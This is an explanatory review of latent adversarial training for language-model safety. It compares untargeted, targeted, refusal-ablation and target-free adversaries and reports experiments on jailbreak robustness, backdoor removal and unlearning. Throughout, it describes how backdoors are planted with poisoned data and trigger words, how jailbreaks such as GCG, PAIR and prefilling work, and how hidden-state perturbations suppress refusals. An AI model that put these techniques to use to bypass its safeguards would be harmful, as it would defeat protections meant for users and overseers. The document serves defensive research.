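# Untargeted and targeted latent adversaries in language model safety training

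## What are latent adversaries, and how do the kinds differ?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network while a second procedure disturbs the network's internal state. In language models, it is usually used for safety. The developer starts with a model that refuses most dangerous requests, disturbs its internal state so that it stops refusing, and then adjusts its weights until it refuses despite the disturbance. The adversary is the code in the training loop that picks the disturbance. Researchers have built it in four main ways, and most groups that proposed a new design reported that it matched or beat the earlier ones.

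### Tokens, layers and refusals

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta that appears in several of the experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. As Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write it, each layer only adds to what is there:

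$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the two modules. The running sum is called the residual stream, and "hidden state" or "latent" almost always means its value at a chosen layer. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer only adds to the sum, a vector inserted at layer 8 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

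In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They change the weights to reduce a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired response. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

This training works best on requests that resemble the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way, the rate of harmful replies to plainly worded requests fell from 10.4% to 4.9%. The training did not help against GCG, an attack that searches for text to attach to the request. GCG succeeded 27.1% of the time before the training and 28.3% after.

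### The min-max problem

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and trains it on the attacked examples. Later work borrows its formulation from an image classification paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which posed it as two nested optimizations. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer step keeps that perturbation and updates the weights to reduce the loss.

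Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation from the input to a hidden layer. Split the model into a lower part $f$, which turns a prompt into hidden states, and an upper part $g$, which turns hidden states into output. With length as the measure of size, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

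where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a prompt, $y_i$ for the desired response and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation. The L2 norm $\|\delta_i\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget: the adversary may push in any direction, but only so far. With no budget it could swamp the hidden state, and the upper layers would have nothing of the prompt left to work with.

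No formula gives the best $\delta$, so most implementations approach it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The adversary computes which small change to $\delta$ would raise the loss fastest, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and shrinks the result if it has outgrown the budget. Then it repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v) = v \cdot \min\!\big(1,\ \epsilon / \|v\|_2\big)$$

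With a budget of 6, a perturbation of length 9 is scaled down by multiplying every entry by two thirds. Six is a realistic budget, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it in a reimplementation of LAT, with 16 rounds of PGD for each inner step and four gradient steps on the weights for each outer step.

The min-max view is attractive because if the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation within the budget can do much damage. In practice, this depends on the inner step finding a perturbation close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that much worse perturbations are hard to find with gradients. This is good evidence about small image classifiers, but the same can't be assumed for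 the hidden states of a language model. Even if it held there, a guarantee would cover vectors of length up to $\epsilon$, not sentences.

The outer step also has to keep the model helpful, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. To do this, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a benign term, which they compute on harmless prompts without perturbation. One version of the term rewards ordinary helpful replies, and another penalizes the model for drifting from the next-token probabilities it had before training. After training, the model runs without the adversary.

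### Why disturb hidden states at all

Text is hard to attack with gradients because it is discrete. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but can't move a word slightly toward another word. Casper and colleagues note that tokenization is not differentiable, so PGD cannot run on the words themselves. Search methods can swap tokens one at a time, but a single attack can take thousands of model evaluations, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout.

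Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe how researchers got around this problem. Researchers first perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and then hidden states in later layers. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reported that attacks on embeddings take orders of magnitude less computation than attacks on text, and that the resistance a model gains from them can carry over to text attacks. They found this transfer experimentally, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, train on both kinds of attack together rather than rely on the transfer alone.

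A second reason to use latent adversaries is to address failures that nobody has found yet. A backdoor, for instance, is a behavior planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be any string, and a developer who does not know it cannot put it in a training prompt. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that perturbing hidden states could activate the mechanism behind a failure without the input that normally causes it, because hidden states represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than raw text does.

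Every prompt produces some hidden state, but most possible hidden states correspond to no prompt. A latent adversary changes the vectors directly, so it can produce states that text cannot. Training against these states helps if some of them resemble the effect of an undiscovered jailbreak, but it wastes effort if the model learns to resist states that never arise. Casper and colleagues tried to limit this waste by clipping the perturbed values to the range observed in the current batch of data.

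They say explicitly that they are not worried about an attacker with access to hidden states. In their threat model, the danger comes through the input, as a jailbreak, a backdoor trigger or some anomaly that testing missed, and the perturbation stands in for it. The evidence that counts is therefore how a model handles actual text, not whether it withstands hidden-state perturbations. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, since anyone who runs them can edit their hidden states. Yu and colleagues include such an attack among their tests.

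Casper (2024), in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compared the approach to a safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum expected load. The comparison explains the aim well, but it is limited because engineers can measure a load, whereas Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent perturbation difficult to interpret or to choose on principle. A perturbation budget of 6 therefore does not by itself show whether the training attack was stronger or weaker than a real jailbreak.

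### Four ways to choose the perturbation

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits three designs into a single scheme. An inner step constructs a vector to add to the model's hidden state, and an outer step trains the model to behave safely with that vector added. The designs differ in how the inner step constructs the vector. The paper's comparison omits a fourth design, the older untargeted adversary, which fits the same scheme.

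| Adversary | What it optimizes | Data it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Higher loss on the desired response | Prompts with desired responses | What the model does instead, which may be harmful or mere nonsense |
| Targeted | Higher probability of a given undesired response | Prompts, each with a desired and an undesired response | Harmful behavior unlike the written examples |
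| Refusal-ablation | Nothing; a formula removes the refusal feature | Harmful and harmless prompts, with refusals for the outer step | Failures that do not run through that one feature |
| Target-free | Large and varied shifts in later hidden states | Harmful prompts, with refusals for the outer step | Whether a large shift is also a harmful one |

The refusal feature in the third row is a direction in hidden-state space that separates harmful from harmless prompts and largely determines whether the model refuses. A few forward passes are enough to estimate it, so this adversary does no gradient search.

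When a user asks for help with a crime, the desired response is a refusal. An untargeted adversary succeeds once it makes that refusal unlikely, even if the model would then produce gibberish. A targeted adversary pushes the model toward a particular compliant response. The refusal-ablation adversary makes later layers process the request as if it were harmless. A target-free adversary learns a set of vectors, selected to change the hidden states in later layers strongly and in different ways from one another.

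Chen and colleagues object that each inner step in the targeted and refusal-ablation designs yields one vector, so the model trains against only one way of going wrong per prompt. This is true of a single prompt, but it understates the variety across prompts, since Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for every example. Chen and colleagues also concede that all these methods, including their own, explore only straight-line moves away from the states the model already occupies, because they work by adding a vector.

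"Untargeted" and "target-free" sound alike, but an untargeted adversary uses the desired response at every step, while a target-free adversary uses no output text. "Untargeted" also has two meanings. Casper and colleagues define it as maximizing the training loss, whatever the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues, in a comparison with their targeted method, use it for an adversary that steers the model away from refusing but not toward any particular response.

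On a dataset of refusals, maximizing the loss and pushing the model away from the refusal are nearly the same objective. Let $p$ be the probability of the refusal. Maximizing the loss means maximizing $-\log p$, while the usual way to push away from a response is to minimize $-\log(1-p)$. Both lower $p$, but the first has its steepest slope when $p$ is close to 0 and the second when $p$ is close to 1. The objectives differ more on other data. In their text-generation experiments, Casper and colleagues trained on replies that people had preferred or labeled harmless, many of them answers to everyday questions. Making such a reply less likely has no special connection with harmful compliance, so results for "untargeted" training on that data may not hold for refusals.

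### Attacks and measures

Five attacks recur in the experiments. In a direct request, the attacker asks for the harmful content without disguise. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to find a suffix for the request, often a nonsensical one. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model writes the jailbreak and revises it after each failure. Many-shot prompts put a long series of example exchanges before the request.

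The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. Another model usually judges the replies, because there are too many to read by hand, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran the PAIR attack against an unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it succeeded 8.9% of the time according to the StrongREJECT grader and 54.0% according to the grader from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and standard attacks. Even the lower figure may be too high, because their manual checks suggested that in some cases most of the successes StrongREJECT counted were false positives. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though the methods ranked similarly under both judges.

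Chen and colleagues also use StrongREJECT to grade each reply for harmful compliance. They report the average grade, with lower values meaning a more resistant model. Their figures, such as 49.94 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under GCG before any LAT, are average grades, not percentages of successful attacks.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and it depends heavily on how suspicious the requests look. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused none of the benign requests that Sheshadri and colleagues generated. It failed to comply with 2.8% of those that Yu and colleagues drew from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound risky. It refused about 10% of Chen and colleagues' sample from OR-Bench, whose requests are deliberately close to harmful. Some papers instead report the compliance rate, which is the complement of the over-refusal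 rate, so higher is better.

Researchers commonly measure general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, scored as the share of correct answers. A drop after training suggests that the model lost knowledge or skill along with its harmful behavior. Small differences between papers also mean little on this test, because the same unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 63.8% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests and 65.9% in Yu and colleagues'.

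## How does an adversary with no target work, and what did training against it achieve?

The untargeted adversary is the oldest of the four designs. Researchers had trained image classifiers against perturbed hidden layers since at least 2018, mostly as a low-compute way to resist small changes to pixels. Jermyn (2022) took up the technique in *Latent Adversarial Training*, an AI Alignment Forum post tagged "deception". Casper and colleagues, who credit that post and 2019 posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, extended the method to backdoors, unfamiliar attacks and language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

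The paper by Casper and colleagues dates from 2024 and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Its largest model, Llama-2-7B-chat, came out in 2023. The paper's results are early evidence about a method and include no test against jailbreaks.

### One training step

Casper and colleagues perturbed the hidden states at layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat. In the inner step, they ran the rest of the model from there and used PGD to raise the loss on the desired responses.

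A little calculus shows which way the adversary pushes. Before the model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token $j$ a raw score $z_j$, called a logit. If the desired token is $y$ and the loss is $-\log p_y$, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \ne y$$

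To raise the loss, the adversary lowers the score of the desired token and raises all the others, each in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose a refusal should open with "I", which has a probability of 0.90, while "Sorry" has 0.07 and "Sure" has 0.02. The adversary then pushes toward "Sorry" three and a half times as strongly as toward "Sure", although "Sorry" would probably open another refusal. Because the adversary controls the scores only indirectly, through the hidden state, they don't move in exactly these proportions. But the objective does not favor harmful alternatives over harmless ones.

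Casper and colleagues keep the adversary near realistic hidden states by clipping activations, the individual numbers that make up those states. They find the smallest and largest values across all neurons in the unperturbed batch and set any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If the batch's values range from −8 to 12, a value that the adversary has pushed to 14 becomes 12.

Clipping restrains the adversary only loosely. A neuron that normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 could move to 5 without leaving the batch's overall range. Clipping also applies to each number separately, so it allows combinations of individually ordinary values that no prompt would produce.

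The outer step can change all of the model's weights, including those in layers below the perturbation. The code then discards the perturbation and computes a new one for the next batch. In these experiments, the objective had no separate benign term. The model learned to produce good responses under attack, and the experimenters measured afterward how well it performed without an attack.

### The random control

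Fine-tuning with random noise can change a model, so Casper and colleagues ran the same training with random latent perturbations of the same norm to isolate the adversary's effect. If random perturbations had worked equally well, the gradient search would have been unnecessary.

However, vectors of equal length can have different effects. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a random vector of length 6 typically extends only about 0.09 along any one direction ($6/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.09$). An adversary that puts the same length entirely into one damaging direction moves the state 64 times as far that way. The control can therefore rule out that any disturbance of a given size would be enough, but it can't show that the damaging directions resemble those a real attack would use.

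Casper and colleagues also compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs, which they implemented for text by perturbing the embeddings. In the language experiments, the two methods therefore differ mainly in how deep in the network they apply the perturbation. Neither trains on adversarial text, so these experiments don't show how LAT compares with training on text attacks.

### Planting failures and trying to remove them

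In every experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data with no examples of the triggers. In the second stage they used random perturbations, input or embedding perturbations, or LAT. They repeated this stage with different perturbation budgets and saved checkpoints along the way.

The researchers plotted each checkpoint's performance on ordinary data against its performance on the planted backdoors or on unfamiliar attacks. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures. A larger area under the frontier means a method offers better tradeoffs between the two.

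In the image experiment, LAT's gain in this area was 68% larger than ordinary adversarial training's for both unfamiliar attacks and backdoors triggered by a patch in the picture, and 1.5% larger for backdoors triggered by natural features.

The frontier is a generous way to score a method meant for unknown failures. Finding the best checkpoint requires measuring robustness to the specific attack or backdoor, which a developer can't do for an unforeseen failure. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to perturb based on both clean and robust performance. They acknowledge that LAT was less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. Their results show what LAT can achieve with good settings, but are less useful for working out how a developer would find them.

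### Text classification

Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model, as a classifier to recognize passages that describe a person being injured. The data came from earlier work at Redwood Research on classifiers for high-stakes settings. They treated passages labeled "unsure" as describing an injury and balanced the two classes.

The training data contained eight planted backdoors, each a single mislabeled passage copied 250 times. One passage described a robot violently attacking "you" but was labeled "non-injurious". Another said that things had gone well and everyone had turned out fine, but was labeled "injurious". These are more like eight memorized wrong answers than a typical backdoor with a hidden trigger.

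LAT perturbed layer 3 during the clean-up. The unfamiliar attacks were passages people had written to fool classifiers. Casper and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random injurious passage as more injurious than a random harmless one.

LAT improved the area under the frontier 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did on the human-written attacks, and 1.0% more on the backdoors. But some of the best checkpoints came from the other methods, including random perturbations. LAT's advantage was in the middle of the curve, where the model balances clean and robust performance most evenly.

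Both margins are small. Casper and colleagues picked layer 3 after a sweep across layers in this same experiment, which gave LAT a setting to tune that embedding perturbations lack. The backdoor score is also coarse because each label has only four planted passages. That leaves 16 pairs to compare, and reversing the order of one pair changes a checkpoint's score by about 6 percentage points. The experiment is fair evidence that perturbing an early hidden layer works at least as well as perturbing the embeddings, but weak evidence that it works better.

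### Text generation

For text generation, Casper and colleagues ran the experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat on two datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data contains pairs of chat replies, one preferred and one rejected. BeaverTails, a safety dataset, contains replies labeled "harmless" or "harmful".

They first made the model worse on purpose by fine-tuning it, for each dataset, on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate the mixture of good and bad web text that models are trained on. They also planted eight backdoors by poisoning 25 desirable examples for each. The triggers were words from the NATO phonetic alphabet, and the responses were nonsense. For example, "charlie" was meant to trigger "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!"

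The second stage used 10,000 desirable examples and no undesirable ones. Casper and colleagues then measured the model's loss on desirable text, undesirable text and the planted strings. A good result is low loss on the desirable text and high loss on the other two, which means the model has become unlikely to produce them. They did not ask the model harmful questions and grade its answers.

The Anthropic data did not show which method removed undesirable text best. All the checkpoints lay roughly on one line, so any increase in the loss on rejected replies came with a matching change on preferred ones. Casper and colleagues infer that the rejected and preferred replies are very similar, in which case the dataset could hardly have shown an advantage for any method. On BeaverTails, where the labels separate harmful text from harmless text, LAT gave better tradeoffs than embedding perturbations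 throughout. This is the paper's most direct evidence that an adversary with no harmful target can help a language model unlearn harmful text.

LAT removed backdoors better than embedding perturbations did on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, although the planted strings were identical. BeaverTails was the only case in the paper where ordinary adversarial training did broadly better, though LAT was still better at removing harmful text there. Casper and colleagues conclude that the dataset affects which method works better, but they don't identify which property of the data matters.

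### When the training strengthened a backdoor

In some of the Llama runs, the clean-up made the model more likely to produce the planted strings instead of less likely. The loss on those strings fell below its level at the start of the second stage. This happened on both datasets and with LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations. None of the training data in the second stage contained a trigger.

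Casper and colleagues write that the harm occurs for "certain configurations and stopping times", and elsewhere they blame poor configuration. They don't identify a perturbation budget or training length that causes it, or propose a mechanism. They note that Hubinger and colleagues had found another case in 2024 of adversarial training entrenching a backdoor in a language model. In their image experiment, ordinary adversarial training also made the model less robust to unfamiliar attacks than it had been before, at most checkpoints from most runs.

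Random perturbations, used as a control, could also strengthen the backdoors, so the effect does not require a gradient-based adversary. All three methods involve further fine-tuning on desirable examples with some kind of disturbance. The comparison did not include fine-tuning without any disturbance, so it is unclear whether the disturbance contributes to the effect. The clean-up data may have resembled the desirable examples in which the backdoors had been planted, and so reinforced the backdoors, but the experiments do not test this.

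Casper and colleagues could detect this failure because they had written the planted strings themselves and could measure the loss on them at every checkpoint. A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the model's performance on ordinary data, and can't tell whether a training run weakened the backdoor or entrenched it. Casper and colleagues warn of a related danger in their impact statement, that developers may gain a false sense of security from a model that withstands latent attacks.

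### Is it better to have no target?

The argument for an untargeted adversary starts with the number of possible inputs to a language model. In his talk, Casper said that nobody can make a model safe by checking them all, so red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, look for the failures that seem most important. They will always miss some. He wanted methods that reduce the number of missed failures and help developers estimate how many remain.

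Untargeted LAT suits the first aim because it needs no example of a failure. The BeaverTails experiment gives this some support, since the clean-up stage used no harmful text but still made the model less likely to produce it.

Casper and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model that withstands a latent adversary should withstand attacks through text, because the adversary can reach hidden states that no prompt produces. But this holds only if the adversary's budget is large enough to cover the change that a real attack makes to the hidden states. A jailbreak may add hundreds of tokens to a request, and the resulting hidden states may be too far from those of the plain request for a small budget to cover.

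The main argument against using an untargeted adversary is that high loss is a poor proxy for harm. Gibberish raises the loss, and so does an equally good answer in different words. Training against such perturbations may teach the model to stay coherent when perturbed, which is useful but different from refusing to help with a crime. The clipping rule limits how far the adversary can go, but has no bearing on whether the result is dangerous. The experiments don't show how often the adversary raises the loss without producing harmful output, because Casper and colleagues measured losses after training and did not report what the model would have written under perturbation.

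Casper and colleagues suggested that future work train a language model never to produce a given set of harmful strings, even when a latent adversary with only weak restrictions tries to make it do so. They thought this might defend against jailbreaks or remove knowledge. Later work took up the suggestion with the targeted adversary, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes as an expansion of the original method. The targeted version loses part of the original method's advantage, because whoever writes the harmful responses must already have some idea of what could go wrong.

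## What changes when the adversary is given a harmful target?

Targeted training starts from written examples of failure. To train models against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) used examples that each contained a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful reply.

Other models wrote most of this data. Mistral-7B, an open model, generated new requests from samples of AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. The researchers kept requests of medium length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group for variety. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to be helpful, supplied the harmful replies, and Llama-2-7B-chat supplied the refusals. The target is therefore easy to obtain, and developers don't have to know in advance which jailbreak an attacker will use. But the examples still reflect the kinds of harm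 on the original list and the way Zephyr complies with harmful requests.

### The attack and the defense

Let $y$ be the refusal and $\tilde y$ the harmful reply to a prompt $x$, and let $P_\delta$ be a probability the model assigns with the perturbation $\delta$ in place. The inner step looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(\tilde y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(y \mid x)\big)$$

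The first term pushes toward the harmful reply and the second pushes away from the refusal. The outer step minimizes the same expression with the two replies swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P_\delta(y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(\tilde y \mid x)\big)$$

The outer step also includes the benign term.

In both steps, the code appends a prewritten reply to the prompt and reads the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply, so the model generates no text. The adversary can therefore succeed by making one particular harmful text more likely, whether or not the model would have produced that text on its own.

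The adversary perturbs only the prompt token positions. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that this is because the attacker and the model train on different completions. The fifth token of a refusal and the fifth token of a harmful reply are different words in different contexts, so a vector fitted to one has no clear meaning for the other. The prompt is the same in both cases. Perturbing the reply would also let the adversary push each next word directly, but a real jailbreak has to work through the prompt.

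The adversary minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$, which is not the negative of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}$, so the two losses do not quite form a min-max problem, and the adversary's perturbation need not be the worst one for the defense. The reimplementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a single objective, the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the harmful reply, which the adversary maximizes and the model minimizes. This changes the "away" term from $-\log(1-p)$ to $\log p$.

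### Two ways to push away from a refusal

To see what that change does, treat refusing as a single choice with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of refusing and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slopes are

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\log p\big) = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big(-\log(1-p)\big) = p$$

The gradient with respect to the refusal logit $z$ has magnitude $1-p$ for an adversary that maximizes $-\log p$ and $p$ for one that minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model refuses. These magnitudes are 0.09 and 0.91 when $p$ is 0.91, and 0.99 and 0.01 when $p$ has fallen to 0.01. The first adversary therefore keeps pushing $z$ down strongly after the model has almost stopped refusing. Cutting refusal from 1% to 0.1% improves its score by 2.3, compared with 0.009 for the second.

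If the adversary's loss has no other term and the search runs to completion, both forms lead to the same perturbation, because both reward a lower $p$. The choice between them matters when the search stops early, when a "toward" term competes for the same budget, or when many tokens contribute to the loss.

As printed for the jailbreak experiments, the formula's "away" term is $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the whole refusal. A thirty-token refusal with a probability of 0.9 at each token has a total probability of only 0.04, so the term would have little effect even though the model is refusing fluently. Sheshadri and colleagues write the term token by token only in their unlearning experiments. Applied that way, it has the most effect on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, including words such as "that" in "I can't help with that", which have little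 to do with the decision to refuse.

The form of the loss also affects how to read the paper's comparison between targeted and untargeted training. Targeted training did much better against prefilling and GCG, and the gap was small for most other attacks. The untargeted adversary in that experiment only had to stop the model from refusing, and Sheshadri and colleagues give no formula for it. The simplest reading is that they dropped the first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ and kept the second. That adversary would weaken as refusal disappears, unlike the plain loss maximization that Casper and colleagues used. But this is an inference, and the paper's general definition of untargeted LAT is loss maximization. If it is right, the comparison doesn't directly measure the method Casper and colleagues used.

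### A worked example

Suppose the model chooses between three openings, with logits of 3 for refusing, 0 for complying and 0 for gibberish. The adversary can move the hidden state along two axes. Each unit along the first raises the compliance logit by 1, and each unit along the second raises the gibberish logit by 2. The perturbation can be at most 2 units long.

| Adversary | Refuse | Comply | Gibberish |
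|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Away from refusal only (untargeted) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Toward compliance only (targeted) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Toward compliance, with $-\log(1-p)$ for refusal | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Toward compliance, with $\log p$ for refusal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The untargeted adversary uses nearly all of its perturbation budget to make the model produce gibberish, because that is the most efficient way to displace the refusal. This makes the model less likely to comply than it was with no attack. Under the targeted adversary, the model still refuses most of the time, but it is about 19 times as likely to comply as under the untargeted one.

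The model then trains on these perturbations. With the untargeted perturbation, the refusal term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}$ is 1.33 and the harmful-reply term is 0.01, so the model is trained almost entirely to recover a refusal from nonsense. With the targeted perturbation, the terms are 0.34 and 0.30. The total loss is smaller, but nearly half of it comes from the harmful reply.

In the last two rows, the adversary has both a "toward" and an "away" term. When the away term is $\log p$, the adversary minimizes $\log p_{\text{refuse}} - \log p_{\text{comply}}$, which is the difference between the two logits. The gibberish logit cancels, so the adversary moves straight along the compliance axis. When the away term is $-\log(1-p)$, the adversary can still reduce its loss by moving from refusal to gibberish, and it uses a little of its budget to do so. In longer replies, the cancellation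 is exact only for the first token, because later tokens in the two replies follow different words.

The example uses slopes that make it easier to push the model from refusal into gibberish than into compliance. If the two slopes were swapped, the untargeted adversary would raise the probability of compliance to 0.72 and need no target. How much a target helps with a real model therefore depends on whether the smallest perturbations that stop it from refusing lead to compliance or to something else, such as gibberish. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the gaps between targeted and untargeted training are small under several attacks, which suggests that an untargeted adversary often finds useful perturbations too.

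### Preferences and texts to forget

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced both losses with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favor one reply over another. DPO compares each probability with $P_0$, the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, which here runs without the perturbation. The adversary computes

$$m = \beta \log \frac{P_\delta(\tilde y \mid x)}{P_0(\tilde y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\delta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

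and minimizes $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. Inside the sigmoid is a difference of log-probabilities, which by itself would reward the adversary for pushing forever. The slope of the whole loss, however, has size $1 - \sigma(m)$, so the push fades once the model clearly prefers the harmful reply. The outer step uses the same loss with the preference reversed. The harmful replies came from Anthropic's preference data, not from the backdoored models, so the adversary had only a vague idea of what the backdoor did.

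In unlearning, the training data is a corpus to forget, such as the Harry Potter books or papers on dangerous biology. There is no natural refusal for the adversary to push away from, so it only makes each next token of the text more likely. In one version, the outer step then lowers those probabilities with the token-by-token $-\log(1-p)$ loss, while a second loss preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. In another, the outer step moves the model's hidden states on the forbidden text toward a fixed random vector. Both versions use the same adversary, so it can be combined with very different defenses.

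### Perturbing the embeddings instead

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues developed a targeted method at about the same time. Their adversary adds a vector to each prompt token's embedding and adjusts it over ten steps to make the harmful reply more likely, using only the sign of each gradient entry. The limit on each token's vector is small, between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The adversary has no "away" term. They suggest computing a second attack that makes the safe answer less likely, but leave it for later because of the extra computation.

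The outer step of CAT raises the log-probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the harmful one. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound, CAT sets cutoffs past which the slope of the loss drops to a thousandth of its earlier value. The CAT paper also tried the $\log(1-p)$ form for the harmful answer, but did not find a model that was both robust and still useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used that form in their defense and reported only small losses in ability. The two papers differ in their data, their benign terms and where they perturb the model, and neither isolates the cause of the different results.

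A second algorithm, CAPO, compares the safe and harmful replies through the same kind of log-ratio as DPO but trains toward a fixed margin. If $h$ is the gap in favor of the safe reply, the loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so with $\beta = 0.25$ the target gap is 2, and larger gaps are penalized as well as smaller ones. This keeps the model close enough to its starting point that CAPO uses no separate set of harmless conversations.

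Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with CAPO but no attack, and found no gain in robustness. At least for that model, any robustness gain came from the perturbation, not from the extra fine-tuning. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, as evidence that robustness to one attack predicts robustness to the other. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so this is weak evidence.

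*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) mathematically analyzes the transfer from embeddings to text in a simplified model with linear attention and a linear embedding layer. Real language models have nonlinear attention and more complex inputs, so the analysis can suggest why transfer happens but can't show when it will.

*SecPO* (2026) found that the approach didn't help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is meant to process. The experiment added ten adjustable embeddings to each training example, starting from common words such as "the" and "and", and varied their position and the length of the inner search. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained using DPO, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across the six configurations, compared with 1.8% for DPO on fixed text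 with no inner search. This result covers only one model and a different threat, but it shows that a continuous attack can add computation to training without adding protection.

### One perturbation for every prompt

The adversaries above compute a new perturbation for each example. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compute a single perturbation and add it to every prompt in the batch. They chose this design after examining six models with planted backdoors. At layer 9 of 32, adding the trigger to different prompts moved the hidden states in roughly the same direction, whatever the trigger's length or position. If a backdoor acts like one fixed shift, a developer can search for that shift without looking for the trigger.

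Their perturbation covers the last five token positions at layer 9. In each inner loop, it starts at zero and follows the gradient over 150 harmful prompts to minimize the loss on the unwanted reply minus the loss on the safe one. The subtracted loss is the $\log p$ form of the "away" term. The published algorithm sets no limit on the perturbation's length, which therefore depends on the number and size of the steps. Because all the prompts share one vector, the adversary can't exploit the quirks of a single prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues speculated that such universal attacks might better target the mechanisms a model relies on most when it misbehaves.

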